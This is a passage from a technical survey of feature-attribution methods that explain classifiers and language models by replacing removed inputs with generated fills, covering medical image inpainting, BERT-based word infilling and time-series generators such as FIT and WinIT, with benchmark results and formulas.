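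*COIN* (Shvetsov, Ariva and colleagues, 2024) trains a GAN to alter a CT scan, without a preselected region, until the classifier's output changes from abnormal to normal. The training penalises unnecessary changes. The difference between the two scans is the explanation. On kidney tumours, its overlap with radiologists' outlines was 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect, against about 0.29 for three attribution methods. Overlap suits the paper's aim of outlining tumours without costly annotations, but it is a poor measure of fidelity to the classifier, because a faithful explanation would score badly if the classifier relied on something other than the tumour.

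Recent medical work with diffusion models mostly uses healthy fills to train classifiers, not to explain them, but it shows how good the fills have become. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on healthy mammograms and used RePaint to fill 1,410 annotated images. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience, who did not know which images were real, rated the fills only slightly below real healthy tissue. Fills for larger lesions were less convincing. The researchers chose not to compare a classifier's predictions before and after filling because they argued that such pairs reveal little about what it has learned. Their caution is reasonable for a single fill, but every method in this section relies on that comparison.

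People can catch bad fills by inspection when there are few fills to check. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery...* replaced skin lesions using prompts for "healthy, smooth, normal human skin", and human reviewers kept 309 of the 334 results. The 1,000 fills behind one LIME map are too many to review this way.

Bad fills were more common when the outlines came from a segmentation model than when a person drew them, according to *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026).

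Adding disease to an image can also reveal what a classifier relies on. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that inserts a chosen abnormality into a real chest X-ray and leaves the rest of the anatomy unchanged. Tests on the edited X-rays showed that leading classifiers often use one disease as a shortcut to diagnosing another. Training on such X-rays reduced this reliance.

Other work from 2026 focuses on controlling where the image is edited. *CLEAR* (2026) confines changes to an editable region and preserves the rest of the image. *SCALE* (2026) edits microscope slides of cancer tissue, which are far too large for a diffusion model to process at once. It edits one window at a time and overlaps the windows so that each new edit has to fit the previous ones. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) works out the change from healthy to diseased using only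 the classifier. This avoids the errors a generative model would introduce, but also loses what such a model learns about how real tissue looks.

### Cost, and one fill or many

Each explanation requires between one and several thousand fills. Some of the times below are estimates, based on the 0.2 seconds DeepFill takes per image on a graphics card when filling images one at a time.

| Method | Fills per explanation | Time per explanation |
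|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch with DeepFill | 4,356 | about 15 minutes (estimate) |
| LIME with DeepFill | 1,000 | about 3 minutes (estimate) |
| MP2 with DeepFill | at most 392 | up to 80 seconds (estimate) |
| FIDO with DeepFill | at least 1,200 | about 1 minute |
| Major and colleagues' search | about 100 | 27 seconds |
| Seal removal with Stable Diffusion | 1 | 4.5 seconds |

FIDO takes less time than expected from its number of fills, presumably because it processes several masks together. Stable Diffusion is quick here only because the seal study needs one fill per image. With simple boxes instead of precise outlines, each image took 3.0 seconds. At that speed, the 1,000 fills for one LIME map would take 50 minutes. Faster diffusion models may reduce this time. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a survey, describes one for brain scans that needs as few as two denoising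 steps.

Other methods move the slow computation into training, as FastSHAP does for Shapley values. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major et al., 2020) trains a network to output the region that the slow search would look for. The network needs the inpainter only during training and then produces 75 mammogram maps per second, about 2,000 times as fast as the search. The GAN that Shvetsov and colleagues built for CT scans also needs only a single pass, after about 20 hours of training. Both must be retrained for each new classifier.

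A single fill is a weaker basis for an explanation than its realism suggests. One fill can be enough for a small patch because the possible fills hardly differ, but a gap the size of a seal could contain ice, water or rock. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues found two edits that looked almost the same, but one produced no detection and the other produced a false seal detection with a confidence of 0.45. Fixing the random seed makes such a result repeatable, but the result still depends on which fill the model happened to generate.

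LIME and FIDO remove each region many times, together with different neighbours, so the chance effects of individual fills tend to average out. This protects them only partly, because the inpainter's systematic biases remain. DeepFill and LaMa always return the same fill for a given image and mask, so rerunning them doesn't help. A diffusion model can produce different fills for the same image and mask, and generating ten for each seal photograph would take less than a minute.

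## Replacing words with a masked language model's predictions

Deleting a word or overwriting it with a placeholder, the usual ways to remove it, often leaves the sentence ungrammatical. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a sentiment classifier that correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive but treats all ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review then changes the prediction and makes that word look important, while no word in a negative review looks important because the prediction stays negative.

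A masked language model can suggest words that fit the gap left by a removed word. The best known is BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. It gives each of the 30,522 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. For a single missing word, BERT directly provides the conditional distribution that table and image samplers have to construct.

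### Input marginalization

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use these probabilities to score each word $x_i$ of a sentence:

1. Hide $x_i$ and let BERT compute the probability $p(w\mid x_{-i})$ of every token $w$, where $x_{-i}$ is the rest of the sentence.
2. Put each $w$ in the gap and run the classifier to get $f(x_{-i},w)$, the probability of the class being explained.
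3. Average these outputs, weighting each by BERT's probability:
$$v=\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{-i},w).$$
4. Score the word by its weight of evidence, as in prediction difference analysis: the log-odds of $f(x)$ minus the log-odds of $v$, in bits.

This is conditional leave-one-out, and because the sum covers the whole vocabulary, it has no sampling noise.

One of their examples is the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, so the comma scores 2.5 bits. BERT's alternatives to the comma include "a", which has a likelihood of 0.009 and gives a positive probability of 0.977, and "not", which has a likelihood of 0.002 and gives 0.457. If the comma itself has all the remaining likelihood, the likelihood-weighted average probability is 0.978 and the comma scores only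 0.07 bits.

Running the classifier 30,522 times per word is slow, and most tokens are so unlikely that they barely affect the average. Kim and colleagues therefore keep only tokens with a likelihood above $10^{-5}$ and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. This leaves 791 tokens per position on average, and the resulting scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. A threshold of $10^{-3}$ leaves 33 tokens and gives a correlation of 0.993. Always keeping the 100 most likely tokens gives a lower correlation, 0.982, because some gaps have many plausible fillers and others only one.

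Harbecke and Alt developed nearly the same method in the same year. They draw 100 words from BERT for each position and subtract probabilities instead of log-odds. They also report the standard deviation of the outputs, which measures how much the prediction depends on the word in that position, regardless of what the original word was.

### What the first papers found

Kim and colleagues tested their method, input marginalization, on SST-2, a collection of short movie reviews. They used a version of the deletion test that replaces up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, with words from BERT. The average area under the curve across 700 reviews was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for an unknown-word token and 0.528 for the padding token (lower is better).

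They also used the sentiment tags that SST-2 gives individual words. Input marginalization placed 72% of the positive words in a positive review among its ten highest scores, compared with 64% for the padding token. Neutral words scored 0.053 on average with input marginalization and 0.175 with the padding token. But many neutral words, such as "the" and "of", are easy to guess, so they would score low even if the classifier relied on them.

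A similar doubt applies to an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on movie reviews. In one explanation, the score for "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and the score for "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They count this as an improvement because neither word expresses an opinion. But the classifier did not change, so the scores fell only because BERT had become better at guessing the words.

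Infilling detected some effects that overwriting words with the padding token missed. For example, when "bit" softens "disappointing", many likely replacements, such as "very", would make the review harsher. Input marginalization therefore counted "bit" as evidence against the negative class.

Harbecke and Alt compared their scores with those from deleting words, using classifiers for three tasks. The average correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for movie reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A low correlation is to be expected for grammaticality, because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, while BERT usually finds a word that fits. The correlations show that the two methods' explanations differ, but not which are better. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there was no general test for this.

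One review reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The word "forced" scored highly with infilling but not with deletion. BERT's suggested replacements included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and with each of these the classifier labeled the review positive. The two scores can both be right, because deletion tests whether the remaining words are enough for the prediction, while infilling compares "forced" with the words one might expect in its place.

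### A re-examination with six measures

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) added word deletion, a baseline that Kim and colleagues had left out. They explained the predictions of BERT-based classifiers on SST-2, e-SNLI (classifying how two sentences are related) and MultiRC (reading comprehension). The examples average about 20, 24 and 299 tokens, respectively.

A faster version of the method averages over only BERT's ten most likely tokens, which hold between 81% and 92% of the probability. On SST-2, this barely changed the ordinary deletion test result, from 0.4783 to 0.4732. But the scores for individual reviews had an average correlation of only 0.72 with those from the original method. The shortcut is therefore good enough for comparing methods but risky for interpreting a single explanation, where a rare alternative such as "not" may matter.

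Pham and colleagues ran two versions of the deletion test, one that deletes the top-ranked words and one that replaces them with BERT's top prediction. The table shows the area under the curve, where lower is better.

| How the explanation removes a word | SST-2, test deletes | SST-2, test uses BERT | e-SNLI, test deletes | e-SNLI, test uses BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.4732 | 0.4922 | 0.3912 | 0.2816 |
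| Padding token | 0.4374 | 0.4970 | 0.2798 | 0.3240 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.4464 | 0.5047 | 0.3742 | 0.3636 |
| Deletion | 0.4241 | 0.5065 | 0.2506 | 0.3328 |

In tests that deleted words, deletion came first and input marginalization came last. Input marginalization came first when the test replaced words with BERT's predictions. The ranking reversed in the same way on SST-2 when the researchers replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a later masked language model. Each method does well on the test that removes words the same way it does, so the original result is weak evidence for input marginalization.

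Retraining tests are less affected by this problem. The researchers removed the top-ranked 10%, 20% or 30% of words from every SST-2 review, trained five new classifiers each time and averaged their accuracy. Accuracy on the original reviews was 92.6%, and a larger drop from that figure is better. The last two rows concern LIME, which is discussed below.

| Explanation | Deleted: 10% | 20% | 30% | Filled by BERT: 10% | 20% | 30% |
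|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 89.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Deleting one word | 74.6 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| Input marginalization | 76.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 67.7 |
| LIME | 75.5 | 75.3 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 70.6 |
| LIME with BERT | 74.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 74.1 | 70.4 | 70.5 |

Deletion and input marginalization both did far better than random scores and differed little from each other. Only one of the six differences between them was statistically significant, in favour of deletion ($p=0.037$), and one such result in six could easily be chance. The test therefore doesn't show that infilling is either better or worse than deletion.

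Deletion agreed better than input marginalization with the words that people had marked as important. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.534 against 0.519 on SST, and 0.521 against 0.457 on the e-SNLI words that all three annotators had marked. The gap was widest on MultiRC, at 0.232 against 0.093, but MultiRC's annotators marked whole sentences, and the researchers counted every word in them as important. This penalizes a method that gives predictable words low scores. As with tumour outlines, agreement with people is also a weak test of fidelity.

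For the sixth measure, the researchers replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers, which should change an explanation of the classifier a lot. On SST-2, 71% of word scores changed sign with deletion and 62% with input marginalization. On e-SNLI, the figures were 56% and 50%. Some words scored close to zero under input marginalization both before and after the change, so their scores gave little information about the classifier.

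### Why "stepping" cannot score highly

One SST review calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". When "stepping" is hidden, BERT guesses it with a probability of 0.9793, and its next choice, "rolling", gets 0.0050. Almost all of the average therefore comes from the original sentence. If $p$ is BERT's probability for the original word, then $v\ge p\,f(x)$, so

$$f(x)-v\le(1-p)\,f(x).$$

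Suppose the classifier gives the review a 0.95 probability of being positive. Even if every replacement other than "stepping" reduced this to zero, the average would be $0.9793\times0.95\approx0.93$. "Stepping" can therefore score at most 0.02 in probability, or about half a bit in log-odds, even if the classifier relies only on that word. Conditional removal gives little credit to any predictable feature, and context makes many words predictable.

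Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first choice was the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, where it has more context to use. In those cases, its probability for the word averaged between 0.81 and 0.86, which limits the score of a typical such word to less than 0.2 in probability. BERT also correctly guessed 41%, 43% and 69% of the words that people had marked as important.

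The researchers write that highly predictable words always score near zero. This is true for differences in probability, but not always for differences in log-odds, which input marginalization uses. If the classifier's prediction is 0.9996, as in one of their examples, the upper limit on the score for "stepping" is more than five bits, because log-odds magnify small changes near certainty.

Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the limit, but the average would include only words to which BERT assigns very low probability. For "stepping", their combined probability is 0.02. Pham and colleagues reject this option because it would bring back the unnatural sentences that infilling is supposed to avoid.

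### Why infilling helped LIME

Deleting one word seldom causes a classifier to make an error. On average, it lowered the accuracy of the classifiers that Pham and colleagues studied by 3.5 percentage points on SST, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. Replacing the word with BERT's prediction lowered accuracy by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points, respectively. Infilling a single word can therefore prevent few errors, but it still gives predictable words lower attribution scores.

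LIME removes about half the words at once, and accuracy on its samples was 16 to 26 points lower. The researchers filled these gaps with BERT's first choice for each word and left the rest of LIME unchanged. This improved LIME's result in all six columns of the table above. The gain was largest, at almost seven points, when they deleted the top 30% of words, so the improvement extends to tests that don't use BERT. The limitation with predictable words also matters less for LIME, because BERT predicts them from only about half the sentence.

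However, infilling did not make LIME agree better with people, and its F1 score on SST fell slightly, from 0.568 to 0.557. LIME with BERT also did not clearly beat the simplest method, deleting one word at a time, which did better in the retraining tests that deleted 20% and 30% of the words. Infilling seems to have fixed a problem that LIME causes by removing so many words.

### Explaining text generators

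A generative language model answers a prompt with text instead of a class probability, so an explanation first needs a number to track. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the average log probability of the original answer $y$, with $\ell$ tokens, given an altered prompt $x$:

$$s(x)=\frac1\ell\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

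If the model returns only text, the MExGen framework measures how similar the new answer is to the original. MExGen first scores whole sentences, then divides the most important ones into phrases or words. It alters at most three of these units at a time.

They also tried replacing words with BERT's predictions and saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. They give no figures, but the result fits what Pham and colleagues found, since a prompt with at most three gaps stays mostly intact.

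*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) relies much more heavily on infilling. It repeatedly picks 30% of the prompt's tokens at random, replaces them with RoBERTa's predictions and measures how far the probability of the model's next token falls. If the fall is large, it raises the replaced tokens' scores and lowers the others. For a prompt that led the model to predict "Nashville", the method gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city" and ignored an irrelevant sentence about a phone call.

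ReAGent's scores, averaged by task or by model, beat those of seven other attribution methods in 17 of 18 comparisons. But when Zhao and Shan replaced RoBERTa's predictions with random words, one of the two measures improved for all six models and the other improved for four. With random words, the method also needed between 9 and 35 times as many rounds to meet its stopping rule, and the extra rounds may have improved the scores by averaging out noise. The experiment shows that plausible replacements make the method much faster, but it doesn't show that they make it more accurate.

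The measures are also unreliable. They keep or drop each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives higher scores keeps more of the text. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that random scores beat DeepLIFT, an established gradient-based method, by 0.132 to 0.087 on one of these measures. The random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 20 for DeepLIFT.

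When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same share of words, ReAGent performed close to random. They tested two models, Llama and Mistral, and measured how well the highest-scoring words preserve the output. ReAGent averaged 0.459 and 0.419 on the two models, against 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. On a measure of how much the output changes without those words, it averaged 0.761 and 0.502, against 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. But to limit computation, they stopped ReAGent after 32 rounds, while it had needed between 108 and 364 on average in the original experiments with RoBERTa. Their result casts doubt on the earlier claims but is not a fair test of ReAGent with as many rounds as it needs.

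### Neutral words, opposites and the model's own guesses

Large language models can also choose the replacements. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) score only the words in a prompt that carry much meaning. They remove these words in three ways: deleting them, replacing them with neutral words from GPT-4o mini, or replacing them with antonyms from a dictionary. Their methods matched or beat TokenSHAP, which deletes tokens of every kind. But one of their variants also deletes words, so the gain may come from ignoring words like "the" rather than from better replacements.

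Replacing a word with its antonym also doesn't remove it in the sense used so far. Covert and colleagues require that $v(S)$ not depend on the removed values, and the choice of "bad" depends on "good". The resulting score measures the effect of reversing the word's meaning, not what the model would do without the word. This can still be useful, for example when looking for words that make an answer biased.

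A generative model can even serve as its own infiller. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, start from the fact that such a model gives a probability to every sequence of tokens. If $x_{-i}$ is a prompt without its $i$th token, Bayes' rule gives the probability that token $w$ filled the gap:

$$p(w\mid x_{-i})=\frac{p(x_{-i},w)}{\sum_{w'}p(x_{-i},w')}.$$

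The score compares the probability of the response $r$ with and without knowledge of the token:

$$a_i=\log\frac{p(r\mid x)}{\sum_w p(w\mid x_{-i})\,p(r\mid x_{-i},w)}.$$

This method is input marginalization without BERT, so a mismatch between two language models cannot distort the result. It requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and computing the sum exactly takes one run for every token in the vocabulary.

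Predictable words still can't score high, because the sum in the denominator includes the original token, so $a_i$ can be at most $-\log p(x_i\mid x_{-i})$. If a model gave "stepping" the same probability as BERT did, the word could score no more than 0.03 bits, however certain the response was. Shilpika and colleagues also report the entropy of each token's distribution, which measures how uncertain the model is about what belongs in the gap. A low score suggests that the token didn't matter if the entropy is high, but if the original token was almost the only option, the score could not have been high.

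### Phrases and sentences

Replacing whole phrases reduces the problem with predictable words. In an e-SNLI example about people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT assigns a probability above 0.96 to each of "hot", "air" and "balloons" when the other two are left in place. If all three are masked, BERT can't use any of them to predict the others. Pham and colleagues therefore suggest that input marginalization may be more useful for phrases than for single words.

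The fills in a phrase must also fit each other. Kim and colleagues handle two missing words $x_i$ and $x_j$ by filling one gap first and showing BERT the result before it fills the other:

$$p(x_i,x_j\mid\text{rest})=p(x_j\mid\text{rest})\,p(x_i\mid x_j,\text{rest}).$$

With 791 candidates for each gap, two gaps give over 600,000 pairs to run through the classifier, so longer phrases require sampling. BERT also puts exactly one token in each gap. *CELL your Model* (2024), which searches for altered prompts that produce contrasting answers, notes that infillers based on BART or T5 can fill a gap with several words.

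Deleting whole sentences has fewer drawbacks, since the remaining text is usually still grammatical. Recent work on prompts mostly deletes units or overwrites them with a fixed token. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that read table rows as text, leaves out entire fields such as "Age: 50". Masking a single token, such as the "5", could leave an invalid age of zero and mislead the model. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests its explanations by overwriting sentences with end-of-text tokens.

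*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and argues that this avoids unnatural inputs. Kim and colleagues had rejected the same token because their classifiers never saw it in training, which made the masked inputs unnatural. Whether the token makes an input unnatural depends on how the model being explained was trained.

Deleting a sentence can still change more than the evidence available to the model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) points out that deleting the question from a prompt removes the task itself, so the question's score is not comparable with that of a sentence from the passage it is about. Large models can also fill in missing text with plausible content from memory. In tests on biographies, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that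 removing important sentences had a limited effect for this reason. A sentence about a famous person may therefore score low because the model had already learned the facts.

Plausible replacements carry a different risk for these models because they can introduce false facts. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares removing personal details from prompts with replacing them with invented ones. In personal conversations, replacing health details worked better than removing them because it helped the model keep an empathetic tone. In tasks that depend on accurate facts, an invented value did much more damage than a missing one. An explanation based on a single fill has the same problem, since changing a dose or date changes the question, and the model's new answer may be correct for the new question. Averaging over many fills reduces the influence of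 any one invented fact, but the model must process the prompt again for each fill.

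## Replacing observations in time series

A time series records the same features repeatedly, such as a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood tests every hour. Each reading (the value of one feature at one time) can get its own attribution score, so an explanation can show which features mattered and when. But a reading is partly predictable from earlier ones, and it may not affect the model's output until hours later.

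The infiller can also condition on the past alone or on both the past and the future, and the choice changes the scores. Suppose a heart rate is 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations above average in three successive hours. The values are normally distributed. Each has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous value and depends on earlier ones only through it. A linear model gives the middle reading a weight of 1, and we score that reading by leave-one-out. Under marginal removal, the reading's expected value is 0, so the score is 2. Given the previous hour, the expected value is 0.9 and the score falls to 1.1. Given the next hour too, the expected value is $0.9\times(1+2)/(1+0.9^2)\approx1.49$ and the score falls to 0.51.

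Conditioning the replacement on earlier readings alone suits a live alarm, where the user wants to know what each new reading added when it arrived. For a finished recording, conditioning on both earlier and later readings is closer to true conditional removal, but it gives little credit to any reading that resembles its neighbours.

### The feed-forward counterfactual

The feed-forward counterfactual, an early method for live predictions, scores each reading as it arrives. A generator samples plausible values for the reading from the patient's history, the model runs on each altered record, and the score is the change in its output. An early draft of *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) used the same recipe and measured the change with the KL divergence:

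$$S_{i,t}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y_t\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y_t\mid X_{0:t-1},x_{-i,t})\big).$$

Here $X_{0:t}$ is the record up to time $t$, and $x_{-i,t}$ is every reading at time $t$ except the one being scored. The method is a form of leave-one-out, so it underrates redundant readings.

The draft tested this score on two simulated datasets. In the first, Spike, the label switches to 1 when the first of three series has a spike, and stays at 1. In the second, State, a hidden state determines which of two features affects the label, and the correct explanation marks that feature whenever the state changes. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 when every important reading ranks above all the unimportant ones. The score's AUPRC was 0.86 on Spike and 0.16 on State, compared with 0.44 and 0.04 for marginal removal.

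### How FIT divides a shift in the prediction

The published version of the method, Feature Importance in Time (FIT), reverses the procedure. It keeps the chosen readings and removes the others that arrived at the same time. For a set of features $S$ at time $t$, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the whole record up to time $t$.
2. Run it on the record up to time $t-1$. The KL divergence between the two outputs is the total shift in the prediction.
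3. Keep the readings in $S$ at time $t$, sample the other readings at that time from the generator, run the model on each completed record and average the outputs.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the output in step 1 and this average. This is the shift left unexplained when only the chosen readings are known.
5. Subtract the unexplained shift from the total shift:

$$I(S,t)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1})\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\big).$$

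Suppose a model predicts death with probability 0.9 on the full record, 0.5 from the past alone and 0.8 when it also has the new blood pressure reading. The total shift is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.368,$$

and the unexplained shift is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx0.037.$$

The blood pressure reading therefore scores about 0.33 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. It would reach the maximum score of 0.368 if it reproduced the final prediction by itself. Scores can also be negative. If blood pressure alone had moved the prediction away from its final value, to 0.3, it would have scored −0.43.

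If two monitors record the same heart rate, either reading alone is enough to recover the prediction, so FIT gives full credit to both readings, whereas leave-one-out gives no credit to either. The scores of individual readings therefore don't add up to the total shift.

Step 2 causes a less obvious problem because it uses the model's previous output instead of an average over readings that might have arrived. If the model raises its prediction simply because another hour has passed, that rise counts towards every reading's score, even if the model ignores that feature.

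### A generator that reads the history

FIT's generator is a recurrent network, which processes the record one time step at a time and keeps a running summary. It samples a short code from this summary and uses the code to produce a multivariate Gaussian distribution over all readings at the next step, including the correlations between features. Once the chosen readings are known, the Gaussian formulas used for tables give the distribution of the rest. The generator never uses later readings, which don't exist yet when a live model makes its prediction.

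FIT evidently needs a good generator. Tonekaboni and colleagues compared this learned generator with two simpler fills, which replaced each missing reading with the previous value or the feature's average. Judged against known answers, FIT had an AUPRC of 0.15 with the learned generator and only 0.03 with either simple fill. On a second measure, where guessing scores 0.5, FIT scored 0.72 with the learned generator, 0.53 with the previous value and 0.48 with the average.

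A Gaussian is a poor fit for some hospital data. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *What went wrong and when?* (2020), noted in a published review that binary values are common in healthcare and that a full covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate with many features. With 28 measurements, the generator must produce 406 variances and covariances for every hour.

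The same reviewer objected, more fundamentally, that FIT credits only immediate effects. Suppose an alarm sounds when blood pressure is low for two hours in a row. The first low reading doesn't affect the alarm when it arrives, so it scores zero, and the second gets all the credit. In their reply to NeurIPS, the researchers defended immediate attribution as useful for real-time predictions. The published paper describes how the method could be extended to delayed effects, for example with a generator that fills several time steps.

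### Scoring delayed effects with WinIT

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, built such an extension, called WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time). To measure the effect of a reading at time $a$ on the prediction at a later time $b$, one can't simply remove that reading, because later readings of the same feature reveal much of what it was. WinIT therefore removes the feature from $a$ to $b$, then removes it only from $a+1$ to $b$, and takes the difference:

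$$I(S,a,b)=i(S)_a^b-i(S)_{a+1}^b.$$

Here $i(S)_a^b$ is the change in the prediction at time $b$ when the readings of $S$ from $a$ to $b$ are unknown. For $a=b$, the score is $i(S)_b^b$. The final score of a reading is its average effect on the predictions in a window of $N$ time steps.

In the blood pressure alarm example, suppose 5% of patients with this history have a low first reading, and 80% of those patients also have a low second reading. Removing the second reading lowers the alarm's probability from 1 to 0.8, so the second reading scores 0.2. Removing both lowers the probability to $0.05\times0.8=0.04$, a total change of 0.96, so the first reading scores the remaining 0.76. The second reading scores less because a patient with a low first reading was already likely to have a low second one.

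For any one prediction, the scores of a feature's readings add up to the effect of removing the whole window. The scores resemble Shapley values calculated by adding the readings only in chronological order. Readings at the start of a change get credit, but those that continue it predictably get little.

WinIT's generator fills in a feature's next several readings using the history of all features up to time $a-1$. It produces a mean and a variance for each step and samples each step independently. As a result, a sampled temperature can jump from high to normal and back within three hours, whereas a real fever usually persists or breaks. A model that responds to sudden changes may then react to these jumps.

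The generator also does not use the other features' values during the gap. If WinIT removes ten hours of systolic blood pressure, the diastolic and mean pressures stay in the record, and a sampled systolic value may fall below the diastolic one, which cannot happen in a real patient. Full conditional removal would prevent this, but systolic pressure would then score close to zero because the other two pressures nearly determine it. WinIT's removal is in effect conditional on the past and marginal with respect to the other readings in the gap.

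### Missing values in intensive-care records

FIT and WinIT were both tested on MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Both methods need one value per feature per hour, but nurses and doctors take measurements at irregular times. For the model that predicts death within 48 hours, Tonekaboni and colleagues averaged all measurements within each hour. They filled in missing blood tests with the last result and missing vital signs with an average. They excluded patients if any feature went unmeasured for all 48 hours, which left 22,988 admissions.

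The generator learns from these fills as well as from real measurements. A blood test result that is carried forward is perfectly predictable until the next result arrives, so it should get almost no credit in between, which seems reasonable. Filling gaps with the average, however, can cause false alarms. If a patient's heart rate is 130 and one hour is missing, the record drops to the average and jumps back, and FIT may give a high score to a measurement that nobody took. The top-ranked readings are therefore worth checking against the original chart.

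The timing of measurements also carries information, because doctors order some tests when they are worried. Replacing a test result doesn't hide that the test was ordered. If a model receives flags for missing values, as the cardiogenic shock warning system CShock does, whoever designs the infilling method has to decide whether to replace the flags too.

### How FIT and WinIT performed

In their own tests on MIMIC-III, Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the readings each method scored highest and measured the drop in the model's AUC, where a larger drop is better. For a model that predicts death, removing each patient's top 50 readings lowered the AUC by 0.133 with FIT and by 0.095 with the next-best method, which replaces readings with uniformly random values. This test used only patients whose risk changed sharply. When the researchers removed the top 5% of readings across all patients,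 the AUC fell by 0.046 with FIT and by 0.045 with DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method. For a model that predicts treatments such as ventilation, three gradient-based methods beat FIT in the top-50 test. The best of them, GradientSHAP, lowered the AUC by 0.072, compared with 0.050 for FIT.

Leung and colleagues tested both methods and added a dataset called Delayed Spike, in which the label switches two steps after the spike. The first three columns show AUPRC and the last two show the drop in AUC on the MIMIC-III death predictions, with higher values better in all five.

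| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike | State | Top 5% removed | Top 50 removed per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 | 0.066 | 0.073 |
| Marginal removal | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

Because of the two-step delay, FIT ranked the correct reading about 168th out of 240 on average, while WinIT almost always ranked it first. WinIT needed a window of at least three steps to do this, and longer windows made little difference. The result confirms the reviewer's objection, although Leung and colleagues designed the dataset to test for this weakness.

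Marginal removal did better than FIT on the ordinary Spike data, with an AUPRC of 0.944. In Tonekaboni and colleagues' draft, the same method scored 0.44 and its results varied widely between runs, so small differences between such tables deserve little weight.

In maps of the hospital data, FIT tended to mark many features in the same hour as important. Correlated features could cause this, as could the way FIT shares out any change in the prediction that comes only from the passing of time.

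FIT took about 353 seconds to explain predictions for 200 patients, compared with 5 seconds for DeepLIFT. WinIT's running time grows in proportion to the length of its window. Leung and colleagues limited computation by averaging only three samples per removal, and found that more samples did not help much.

### Learning masks and replacements

A different family of methods learns which readings to keep and has no need for a generator. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced Dynamask, which gives every reading a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1. It adjusts these values so that the prediction stays the same while only a chosen share of the readings is kept, much as FIDO does with pixels. A masked reading fades into the average $\mu$ of the same feature over nearby hours:

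$$\tilde x_{t,i}=m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}+(1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}.$$

The average includes the reading being removed, so the fill still depends on it. The problem is more serious when values don't change. If a patient's systolic pressure stays at 70 for 48 hours, the nearby average is also 70, so masking has no effect and gives Dynamask no signal that the pressure is important, even if the model predicts death because of it.

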